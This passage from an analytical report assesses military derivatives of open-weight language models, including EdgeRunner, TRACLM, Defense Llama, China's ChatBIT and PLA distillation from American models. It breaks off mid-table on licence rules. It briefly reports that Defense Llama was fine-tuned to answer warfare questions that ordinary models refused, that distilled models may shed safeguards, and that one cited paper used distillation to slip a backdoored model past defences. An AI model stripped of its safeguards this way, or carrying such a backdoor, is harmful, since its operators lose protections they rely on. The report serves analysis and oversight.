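The two wins on the general test are more reliable because it has 5,000 questions, but they amount to 5% fewer errors. Running 12 comparisons also makes a chance result more likely. Dividing the significance threshold by 12 to allow for this leaves both losses significant but only one win, on the general test at medium effort. The loss on the medical test matters most in practice. FitzGerald and colleagues list battlefield medicine among the uses where a local model can match a cloud model, yet at high effort their model made 69% more errors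 than GPT-5 on this test.

The tests may also favour EdgeRunner 20B because the pipeline that generated its training data also produced the AI-assisted test questions, though with substantially different prompts. A search for exact and near matches removed overlapping items, but it would miss a question that asked for the same fact in other words. The model had also been trained to give the kind of answer that the pipeline generates. The cyber test is the only one written without the pipeline, and EdgeRunner 20B has no significant advantage there.

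Another language model, Atla's Selene, marked every answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. One sample question is how artillery units return fire when the enemy is jamming them, and the reference answer lists four methods. Selene could easily mark down a sound answer that named other methods, and would tend to give higher marks to a model trained on similar lists. Officers could test how much this affects the scores by grading a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

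EdgeRunner keeps the questions secret, citing national security, and invites American service members and civil servants to ask for an audit. Secrecy keeps the questions out of other models' training data, but it also means outside researchers have to trust a company that sells the product it is testing.

The largest gap in the military results is the lack of a score for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-20b, without which readers can't tell how much the 1.6 million records improved the model. The results also include no test of the original model with the manuals available to search, although EdgeRunner's software includes such a search. Retrieval may be enough for some military uses. The published code of MATE, an offline assistant for air combat described in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), covers indexing and retrieval from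 a reference manual.

FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two models on six public tests of general ability. The only significant decline in 18 comparisons was in school mathematics at low effort, where errors rose by 29%. They appear to have added military knowledge without much damage to other abilities, though a small decline could have gone undetected.

### Speed and cost on a laptop

The speed figures are for the original gpt-oss-20b, but the derivative should run about as fast because it has the same architecture and number format. For the cost estimates, FitzGerald and colleagues assume an average question has 10,890 tokens of input, most of it earlier conversation, and 2,625 tokens of output. The last column applies those figures to each computer.

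| Computer | Reads (tokens per second) | Writes (tokens per second) | Time for an average question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds |
| MacBook Air, M3 | 365 | 23 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

GPT-5 wrote 155 tokens per second through OpenAI's API, slower than the gaming card but faster than both laptops. A program that keeps the earlier conversation in memory would save most of the reading time, but on the MacBook Air, writing takes nearly two of the 2.4 minutes.

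FitzGerald and colleagues also estimate the annual cost of the same work through GPT-5's API at the prices of the time. It would be $249 for one person asking 25 questions each working day, $6,273 for an AI agent given 25 research tasks a day, and $14,454 for a model checking incoming data every minute around the clock.

These figures estimate cloud charges rather than savings. They leave out the costs of the laptop, its electricity, EdgeRunner's licence and support, and the 40 training runs, as well as the discounts that API providers give for repeated text. They also assume that the local computer can do the work. The monitoring task needs 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output every minute, which the MacBook Air would take about 93 seconds to process. The MacBook Pro could keep up, but it would spend more than a third of its time on the task. An agent's 25 daily tasks would occupy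 the MacBook Air for more than 18 hours, unless it could reuse much of its earlier processing.

For ordinary questions, $249 a year is little compared with the price of a military laptop. The better argument for the local model is that it still works when the network is down.

### TRACLM, the Army's own attempt

The US Army had begun similar work earlier. In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, analysts at its Research and Analysis Center used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise and sort documents from a large field experiment. They ran it on classified networks, where they could not use a commercial service. T0 often did well but had trouble with Army jargon and descriptions of equipment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the centre's attempt to fix these weaknesses with three generations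 of a model called TRACLM.

The developers trained the first generation, based on RedPajama 3B, on the text of more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens. For the second, they trained Llama 2 7B on a more carefully cleaned version of the text, then on 52,000 general questions and answers from the Alpaca data set. It could follow instructions but struggled with follow-up questions. For version 3, they used Mistral 7B and had a larger open model, Mixtral 8x7B, turn the publications into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. Mixtral also evaluated each pair and could make up to ten attempts to produce a good one. The developers mixed these pairs with 300,000 general examples. EdgeRunner's later pipeline uses much the same method on a larger scale.

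The final training run used modest hardware, taking 26 hours on four A100 data-centre cards, or about 72 hours including the time to generate the questions.

Ruiz and Sell tested the models on 577 multiple-choice questions from officers' courses, four language exercises based on Army text, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Officers' questions | Average of five Army tests (calculated) | MMLU |
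|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM v1 (3B) | 31.5 | not calculated | 24.2 |
| TRACLM v2 (7B) | 57.7 | 57.5 | 44.6 |
| TRACLM v3 (7B) | 69.9 | 74.6 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.3 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 67.7 | 66.6 |

Unlike the EdgeRunner paper, this one allows a comparison with a general-purpose model built on the same base. TRACLM v3 beat Mistral 7B Instruct by nine points on the officers' questions, but also by nine points on MMLU, which has little to do with the Army. Some of the gain on the Army questions may therefore come from getting better at multiple-choice tests in general. TRACLM v3 had the highest average mainly because it scored 86 on an exercise in deciding whether one sentence follows another, where Llama 3 scored 59. The untuned Llama 3 did at least as well as TRACLM on the officers' questions, so an army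 that spends months specialising a model may find that the next general release performs just as well.

One of the paper's examples also contains an error. Asked for the eight principles of sustainment (keeping troops supplied), TRACLM v3 gave a list that Ruiz and Sell call perfect recall, but it includes "awareness" where the Army's sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, has "integration". The fine-tuning clearly helped, since a rival model's list was almost entirely wrong. But a wrong item in an otherwise correct list is hard to spot, even for specialists.

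### Defense Llama

Scale AI, a data and software contractor, announced Defense Llama in November 2024, on the day Meta opened its Llama models to American defence users. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It also trained the model to write in the style of American intelligence agencies.

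Dan Tadross, who led Scale's federal work, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that ordinary models declined questions about warfare or answered in a chatty tone, even when the user was an officer running an exercise. Scale therefore used supervised fine-tuning to change what the model would answer, and preference tuning based on the agencies' existing style guides to change how it wrote.

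Tadross said that users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region, already had Defense Llama on some networks. He would not say which units or networks. This claim of real use comes from the seller and doesn't show whether anyone relied on the model's answers. The public evidence of quality is a demonstration in which Defense Llama answered two questions, one about choosing a munition and one about Iranian tactics, that an unnamed commercial model declined. The demonstration doesn't establish that the answers were good, and Scale's announcement contains no test scores.

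Defense Llama is a derivative that users can reach only through Scale's Donovan platform in controlled government environments, so it is not an on-device model. Six months later, Tadross told Nextgov (*For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, 2025) that a smaller model might run on a laptop for planners who could not radio back to headquarters. He was describing an approach rather than a delivered product.

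Other contractors also adapted or used Llama. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was tuning it to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and that Lockheed Martin used it to write code and analyse data. In June 2025 Meta, Llama's developer, bought 49% of Scale, the company behind the model's best-known military derivative, Defense Llama. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) also mentions a new Defense Department deal for Scale with a ceiling of $100 million. The ceiling is the most the department may spend, so it doesn't show how much the department bought or how many people use Defense Llama.

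### One model, many military jobs

EdgeRunner sells a system that adapts a language model to a soldier's job, since a medic, a mechanic and a supply clerk need different manuals. According to Intel's *Enhancing Defense Capabilities with EdgeRunner AI*, the user picks an occupation from a menu and the laptop loads an adapter for it, along with the relevant data. Adapters suit this use because a laptop can store dozens of them beside one base model. The brief is a sales document and includes no test of whether the mechanic's adapter answers mechanics' questions better than the base model does.

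The brief shows two EdgeRunner AI models beneath the adapters, EdgeRunner-Tactical-7B and EdgeRunner-Command-Nested. It mentions Llama and Mistral as examples of models that Intel's software can speed up. On Hugging Face, however, both EdgeRunner models carry the tag "qwen2" and use the program code for Alibaba's Qwen2. That proves only that they have Qwen2's architecture, but a small company is unlikely to have adopted the design and then trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Most likely, these models offered to American troops began as Chinese ones. Both are public, so anyone could check by comparing their weights with Alibaba's.

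EdgeRunner built at least one more model from Tactical-7B, EdgeRunner-Command-7B, which it trained to call software tools, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner-Command-7B*. If Tactical-7B came from Qwen2, then Command-7B is two steps removed from Qwen2, and a buyer who looked only at its immediate parent would see an American name.

Later EdgeRunner models are built on other base models or on undisclosed ones. The occupation assistants that the company opened to military testers in July 2025 ran on a larger model, EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B, according to EdgeRunner AI (2025). EdgeRunner 20B, built on an American model, followed three months later.

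In August 2026 the company announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model made with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. The model was trained partly on data from CamoGPT, the centre's chatbot, which draws on Army doctrine and training material. Aidan Doyle, an engineer at the centre, had argued in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that an Army-specific model would handle the service's acronyms much better and ground its advice in doctrine.

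According to the announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, EdgeRunner-Camo makes up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests. The 37% figure is presumably from the best of the six, and the announcement doesn't name the model used for comparison. It also doesn't name the base model, so outsiders can't tell which model family EdgeRunner-Camo belongs to without examining its weights.

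### What the armed forces have bought, tried and used

In October 2025 EdgeRunner AI signed cooperative research and development agreements with Army and Air Force laboratories, according to its announcement, *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs*. Under such an agreement, a government laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with a company but can't pay it, so the agreement isn't a purchase. The company's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force* (April 2026) does describe a purchase, a fixed-price contract to install its platform over six months to help with equipment-purchasing paperwork. However, a contract for a company's software doesn't show which model the software contains.

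The table separates the derivatives from the platform that the Space Force bought.

| Model or product | Base model | Status on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM | RedPajama 3B, then Llama 2 7B, then Mistral 7B | Research |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Field use on classified networks, according to its maker |
| EdgeRunner's occupation assistants | Unconfirmed for the 24B version | Trial |
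| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | Research |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Not named | Research, with deployment planned |
| EdgeRunner platform, Space Force | Not named | Purchase |

EdgeRunner also has contracts or research agreements with Special Operations Command and the Army's special warfare school, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). It is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. That would be a demanding use of an offline model, but the integration work does not mean that crews are using the software at sea.

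A pilot project in the Pacific is closer to operations, though it provides less information about derivatives. Bala Selvam, a former Marine, became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025. Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces across the region, has its headquarters in Hawaii, 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, which Selvam said is too far to move data efficiently, even by satellite. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes how he took away his colleagues' computers and put up whiteboards in their rooms to show their actual tasks. He returned each piece of software only when someone could say what it was for.

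Selvam then worked with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on small computing clusters, each meant to serve a battalion of a few thousand troops instead of a division of 20,000 or more. At first they assumed that most of the AI work would still happen in Amazon's cloud, but over the following months they came to think that smaller models could do more of it near the troops.

The article doesn't name the language models, which might be open or closed, altered or not, so the pilot isn't a documented use of a derivative. The article also says that some of the new workflows have already been used in the war on Iran, but the official it quotes on this was talking about feeding data into a Pentagon platform, not about language models running near the front.

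Special operations units use generative AI heavily, for instance to allocate resources, but their tools still typically ran in the cloud in May 2026, according to Defense One (2026). Their command was looking for language models that need less computing power. These units have the most obvious need for offline models, so on-device derivatives were probably rare in the rest of the armed forces too.

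The military AI services with the widest reach run closed commercial models on servers. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, intending it for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). The Air Force then announced it would retire its own chatbot, NIPRGPT. The Army kept CamoGPT, which thousands of people reportedly used every day, but returned it to a research role. Oliverio reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, which is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026.

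For office work on a good network, these services have stronger models and need no installation. A supplier may also limit its models to the cloud deliberately, as OpenAI did in its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security lead, explained in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) that this keeps its models out of weapons and sensors. The restriction can't cover gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had already released, and EdgeRunner 20B runs on the kind of disconnected hardware that the agreement rules out for OpenAI's closed models.

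The same article quotes Sherman Williams, an investor in defence start-ups, who argues that a model 85% as capable but available at the front "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach." Williams has a financial interest in this view, but his argument is sound for a unit that has lost its connection, though weaker for a headquarters that still has one.

### Allied countries

There is less public information about America's allies, and much of it concerns models that are not military derivatives. Ukraine has the clearest link to a named base model. In December 2025, its digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma as the basis for a national language model. This is a state derivative for general use, and the choice of Gemma doesn't establish that Ukraine's armed forces use the resulting model.

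In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. It gives the forces access to the company's models on infrastructure that France controls. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show which models French units run or whether anyone has retrained them on military data.

In March 2025 the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence branch, was training a chatbot-like model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Their report didn't establish whether the model had entered service or which existing model, if any, it was built on. It is therefore evidence of a military language model, but not of a derivative of a particular open one.

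Some of NATO's published research started from commercial cloud services instead. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper from Tampere University in Finland for a NATO symposium, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces could use such models, then assessed which of its suggestions Microsoft's Azure cloud could support. Summarising and drafting documents looked immediately practical. Copilot's answers to follow-up questions indicated that delays made it better suited to long-term analysis than to tracking fast-moving events.

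They also had severe concerns about access and security in the cloud, problems that a local derivative is meant to solve. A NATO research group they describe was nevertheless studying how to use commercial models through APIs, with suitable prompts and data. Another group had concluded that military chatbots need accurate knowledge of military language, which US Army analysts had found lacking in T0 in 2022.

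## Chinese military and security adaptations

The best-known Chinese military derivative is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence analysts. Six researchers built it on Meta's Llama and described it in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one was at Minzu University. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the project for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*.

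### ChatBIT

In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues write that existing language models made up too much information for analysts to rely on them in military open-source intelligence, which draws on public information. The researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them.

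Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. The abstract names "LLaMA-13B", which also suggests it was a first-generation model.

The abstract compares ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored higher on every measure, but the measures were BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", an answer that changes 300 to 30 still shares seven of its eight words, while the correct answer "It can hit targets 300 kilometres away" shares only two. A model can therefore score well by using familiar phrasing, which fine-tuning teaches easily, so these scores are a poor test of whether it has stopped inventing facts.

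*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a report for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a detailed and accurate answer, while Vicuna gave a wrong one. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese measure of a weapon's contribution to combat power in more depth. The developers chose both examples, so we can't tell from them how often the model is right.

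Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Many readers took this to mean that ChatBIT itself was 90% as good as GPT-4, and a Tom's Hardware headline credited it with about that level. Even Pomfret and Pang's wording overstates the original result, which compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, not with GPT-4. The Vicuna Team (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 638 points against 693 for ChatGPT, or 92%. Vicuna's developers called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". ChatBIT took a different test, so the figure does not measure its performance.

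Nobody outside the project has established whether the PLA ever used ChatBIT. The researchers wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not say that anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and neither the Defence Ministry nor the researchers replied to questions.

### Did an old Llama make a difference?

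Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies, as Fortune reported.

Meta also played down the importance of ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research, called 100,000 dialogue records a "drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models. She was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Llama already had its general abilities from Meta's training on about a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning needs far less. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama on about 70,000 conversations and spent around $300. A hundred thousand records are plenty to change how a model answers, though they may be too few to teach it much about a subject as broad as military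 affairs.

Meta's other argument, that the researchers had used an "outdated version", is stronger. The base model was 16 months old when the paper appeared, and better models were available, including Chinese ones. Similarly, the US Army's own fine-tuned model, TRACLM, did no better on officers' questions than the next general release of Llama. ChatBIT probably gave the PLA little that it could not have got from a newer model without tuning.

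ChatBIT was one of several projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose the general settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, made quick tactical adjustments. According to Cheung, this raised the reward score in a simulation by about 25–31%, though that score measures success by the researchers' own rules, not against a real radar. Researchers at an institute under Norinco, a state arms maker, worked on using Llama 2 70B to control simulated troops in exercises, and police researchers studied Llama-based tools for summarising incidents and setting priorities.

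Such teams could also apply what they learned about preparing data and tuning a model to the next base model. In December 2024 Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT researchers, and colleagues filed a patent application for a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. By then Llama was one of several options, and the application mentions it alongside three Chinese models, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

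### The move to domestic models

Chinese researchers had practical reasons to leave Llama. Cheung notes that they complained it was trained on too little Chinese text and handled the language poorly. Chinese companies then caught up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how most Chinese laboratories came to publish their weights and argues that this lets them work close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

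Political reasons also favoured domestic models. Jamestown Foundation research from October 2025 describes how Chinese sources present DeepSeek's success as a victory for "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from foreign AI. In practice, this independence matters less with open weights, since Meta could not have switched off a downloaded copy of Llama. But a domestic base model spares commanders from having to justify using an American one for intelligence work. Researchers at a Chinese police university had warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could spread "Western capitalist values" through intelligence work.

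Chinese military purchasing records show a turn to DeepSeek from February 2025, weeks after the company released R1. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and the Chinese defence industry by late May, though that total counts some documents more than once. The documents mentioned DeepSeek significantly more often than Qwen or ChatGLM.

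In its own review, published in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post. Jamestown had reviewed several hundred tenders posted on the PLA's procurement site over six months, but Reuters could not verify all of them, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters' dozen is compatible with Haver's 150, because Haver counted references, including those by defence companies, while Reuters counted tenders from PLA bodies.

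These figures may understate the role of Qwen, because a tender that lists only "DeepSeek" could be for the full R1 or for one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it using Qwen and Llama as bases. At 4.5 bits per weight, the full model takes up about 377 GB, so it needs a server. A unit that wants "DeepSeek" on a laptop or in a vehicle will most likely get one of the smaller models, and therefore a derivative of Qwen or even of Meta's Llama.

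In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". Steering at that speed normally depends on cameras, other sensors and control software, and a language model would be a slow and unreliable substitute. DeepSeek might instead interpret orders or plan a route. DeepSeek's R1 model had come out only in January, so Norinco had very little time to build it into anything important.

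Even with domestic models, Chinese military institutions continued to use Nvidia's A100 chips, which American export rules cover, according to The Decoder's summary of the same review. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters also found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but could not confirm Jamestown's claim of a shift towards Chinese hardware. DeepSeek, Norinco and the Defence Ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. Huawei declined to comment, and Alibaba offered no comment on military use of Qwen.

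### What tenders, patents and papers prove

A tender shows only that an organisation wanted to buy something. In November 2024, for example, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not confirm that anyone supplied them (DroneXL, 2025). A contract award shows that the buyer chose a supplier, but neither document shows that the product worked or that soldiers kept using it.

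Haver looked for intelligence uses of generative AI and found three likely cases of the PLA or defence industry buying or seeking it for this purpose, plus 15 plausible cases with too little detail to confirm. In one of the three, the Beijing company Zhongke Wenge won the bidding for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease in online data. Another was a request for help collecting, translating and analysing internet data. In the third, a state shipbuilding institute wanted tools that supported an "OpenAI interface". Haver concludes that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology, but this inference is weak because many programs for running open models, and DeepSeek's own service, use the same request format. In Haver's account, none of the three buyers specified an open-weight base model.

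A patent application is even weaker evidence of use. It shows that the inventors described a method and sought exclusive rights to it, but they need not have built a working product. The models they mention may be only examples. An Academy of Military Science application on summarising intelligence mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, but also Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never released those three to the public, so the inventors can't have run every model they listed.

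A Norinco research institute applied in late 2024 to patent a way of fine-tuning a military version of ChatGLM, and received the patent in May 2025. The inventors would build nine data sets from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical data and public information. Military specialists would check and supplement the examples used for tuning. The inventors claim that the result could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The patent examiner accepted the invention as new, but the grant is not evidence that Norinco has the secret data or that the model gives good answers.

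A paper is better evidence that someone ran an experiment, since it normally reports data and results. Much more still has to happen before a military unit depends on the system.

Two companies in Haver's study come closer to supplying the military. DataExa sells what it calls China's first military large model, Tianji, and its promotional video indicates that the chatbot for intelligence analysts runs on ChatGLM. TRS based its own range of models, including one for open-source intelligence, on a DeepSeek model. Its annual report suggests that customers for the intelligence model include two military universities and several defence departments. Haver warns that such sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The business also looks small, since TRS's entire open-source intelligence division earned 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) in 2024.

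| Model or project | Developer | Base model | Status on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Academy of Military Science and two universities | Llama 13B | Research |
| Radar-jamming planner | AVIC | Llama 2 | Simulation |
| All-source intelligence model | Norinco institute | ChatGLM | Patent |
| Tianji | DataExa | ChatGLM, at least for its chatbot | On offer, according to its maker |
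| Open-source intelligence model | TRS | DeepSeek | Supplied to military customers, according to its maker |

### American models as teachers

Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models to write training data. In July, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters added about two dozen. Jamestown had published its own account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a day earlier.

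The clearest military case is PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, which Reuters describes as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because PLA unit numbers beginning with 96 belong to that force. According to the Reuters text carried by MyJoyOnline, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, then used the resulting summaries to train a domestic model for use entirely inside military networks.

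The abstract of the unit's paper describes a more modest project. You, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* that many organisations can't accept sending their code to an untrusted outside company. They therefore used example output from GPT-3.5 to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters, which they say summarises code about as well as GPT-3.5. At 16 bits per weight, such a model takes up 0.7 GB. The abstract doesn't mention military code, and sending secret code to OpenAI would have created the problem the researchers wanted to avoid.

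It also follows the abstract of an American paper almost sentence by sentence. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) of the University of Notre Dame described the same method, with a student model of the same size. They gave GPT-3.5 short pieces of public Java code, asked for a one-sentence description of each, and collected 2.15 million summaries. Programmers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those written by the code's own developers in 80% of comparisons. Su and McMillan then trained small models on the GPT-3.5 summaries and published the data.

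With the published data, You and colleagues could therefore have repeated the experiment without sending OpenAI anything. The similarity doesn't prove that they did, but it makes the paper weak evidence that a PLA unit passed secrets to an American company or developed a new technique. The military value lies in the last step, in which a unit would privately run the finished model on its own code.

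In the second case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write artificial examples for training a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories and can't hold a conversation. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to censorship and policing than to war. Anthropic told Reuters that it uses monitoring to detect violations of its rules and that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Losing those safeguards matters little for a classifier, because it has no requests to refuse. Whoever runs it decides what to do with the posts it flags.

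Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. Neither of these two cases shows this, since one student model learned to describe code and the other to sort text. A better example is *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏*, a 2024 paper by Li, Pu and colleagues on teaching small models to reason from a large model's worked solutions. Cheung reports that the researchers used OpenAI's InstructGPT, generated eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The method is general, and four of the five researchers were at Xidian University, a civilian institution. The fifth, Shen Jianan, came from a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force.

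Shen also co-wrote *艾武大模型+* (Cui et al., 2024), which describes a military language model called Aiwu and appeared in the same journal issue. This suggests an overlap between the people who study such methods and those who build military systems, but it doesn't show that Aiwu drew on InstructGPT.

Together, the Reuters story and Cheung's report identify only four papers in which researchers clearly trained a student model on the output of a named American model. In the fourth, a team at a civilian university used GPT-3.5 as the teacher. All the teacher models date from early 2024 or before, so the papers are not evidence that the PLA has distilled any of today's leading American models.

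Parts of Cheung's report also need checking against the papers it cites. It presents one study as an attempt to hide distillation, but the paper's title refers to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model that several parties are training together. Distillation helps the attacker get the tampered model past the defences. That is worrying for other reasons, but it doesn't hide which model served as the teacher. Three of the report's notes also seem to have been swapped, so the note for the North University classifier leads to a paper about attacks on military image-recognition systems.

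### Drones and target recognition

Some of the most plainly military studies in the Reuters review did not involve ChatGPT or Claude. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, so that a drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing its radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

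These student models are trained on the same principle as language models, but they take in images and output labels or positions. They are evidence that the PLA wants AI on board its vehicles, but not that it has put a language model there or taken anything from an American chatbot.

### Lightweighting, and the fear of being copied

Chinese officials use the term "model lightweighting" for making models small enough to run on devices with little computing power. Central and local governments direct subsidies and research money to this work and to edge computing, which means processing data on the device that collects it. Reuters lists drones and satellites among the intended uses. American export controls have made powerful chips scarce in China, which makes models that need fewer of them especially useful there. Large computing clusters are still needed to train the "teacher" models from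 which the smaller ones learn.

Cheung's 2024 report describes PLA experts prioritising small models for front-line use, and Chinese researchers using quantisation and mixtures of experts to run Llama on modest hardware. A patent application from the National University of Defence Technology proposes using small models, including Llama 2 7B, to work out which steps a request for satellite data requires. At 4.5 bits per weight, Llama 2 7B would take up about 3.9 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop. The application also shows that Llama still featured in military research as of October 2024.

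As China's own models improve, its researchers have begun to worry that others will copy them. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", in which an attacker without the weights or training data learns from a model's answers to made-up inputs. The team proposed ways to mask what a model's answers reveal about its logic. This defence makes sense for a model that outsiders can query, but it would be less useful for a captured drone, because the weights themselves may be on board.

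Beijing has responded to the wider American accusations of improper distillation by accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism". But neither the foreign ministry nor the PLA answered Reuters about the military papers, and OpenAI, the Pentagon and the White House didn't either.

### How far public papers represent military practice

Cheung estimates that Chinese military and academic journals publish work one to two years after it is done. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a language model for command and control, fits that estimate. The journal received it in November 2024 and put it online 16 months later. Papers from early 2026 therefore tend to describe the models of 2024, which helps to explain why GPT-3.5 keeps appearing in them.

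Cheung concludes that the papers show the floor of China's capabilities, not the ceiling. That is reasonable for what its researchers know how to do, since they can presumably repeat anything they have published. It doesn't hold for what the armed forces use, because a unit may never adopt a published system. Use could therefore be well below what the papers describe, or above it.

The public record probably overrepresents university experiments and routine office systems relative to the tools that matter most in operations. A team with a successful model on a classified network has good reason not to publish, and buyers don't have to list sensitive purchases on a public website.

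The way analysts search adds a bias in the other direction, because looking for papers that mention distillation, Llama or DeepSeek can make the practice seem more common than it is. China's military universities and defence companies publish on a huge scale, and neither Reuters nor Cheung says how many comparable papers used no American model. Without that number, the review's total of 80 shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. A broad definition of "military-linked" enlarges the total further, because it can include a civilian project with one author from a police laboratory.

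According to The Decoder, three Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years and found tests of AI in unmanned vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and disinformation. The requests are good evidence of broad interest in AI, but they cover every kind of AI, and a request for a ship tracker is not evidence of interest in language models.

Chinese military authors are divided about large models. The official newspaper *PLA Daily* argued in August 2024 that they can draft intelligence briefs but can't replace up-to-date information. Another 2024 article, *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, predicts that such models will greatly benefit command systems but warns that their weaknesses could be catastrophic. Haver adds that developers who want to sell to the PLA have reason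 to make their models ideologically safe, and that a model repeating what superiors already believe about an adversary could make a crisis worse.

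## Licences, export controls and other rules on derivatives

When Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama, Meta replied that the project broke its rules, but Meta had no way to stop it. Rules on derivatives can apply at five stages, which differ mainly in who can see a breach: when a developer releases weights, a site hosts them, someone modifies them, an organisation buys the modified model, and someone uses it.

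| Point | Whom a rule can bind | Who could notice a breach |
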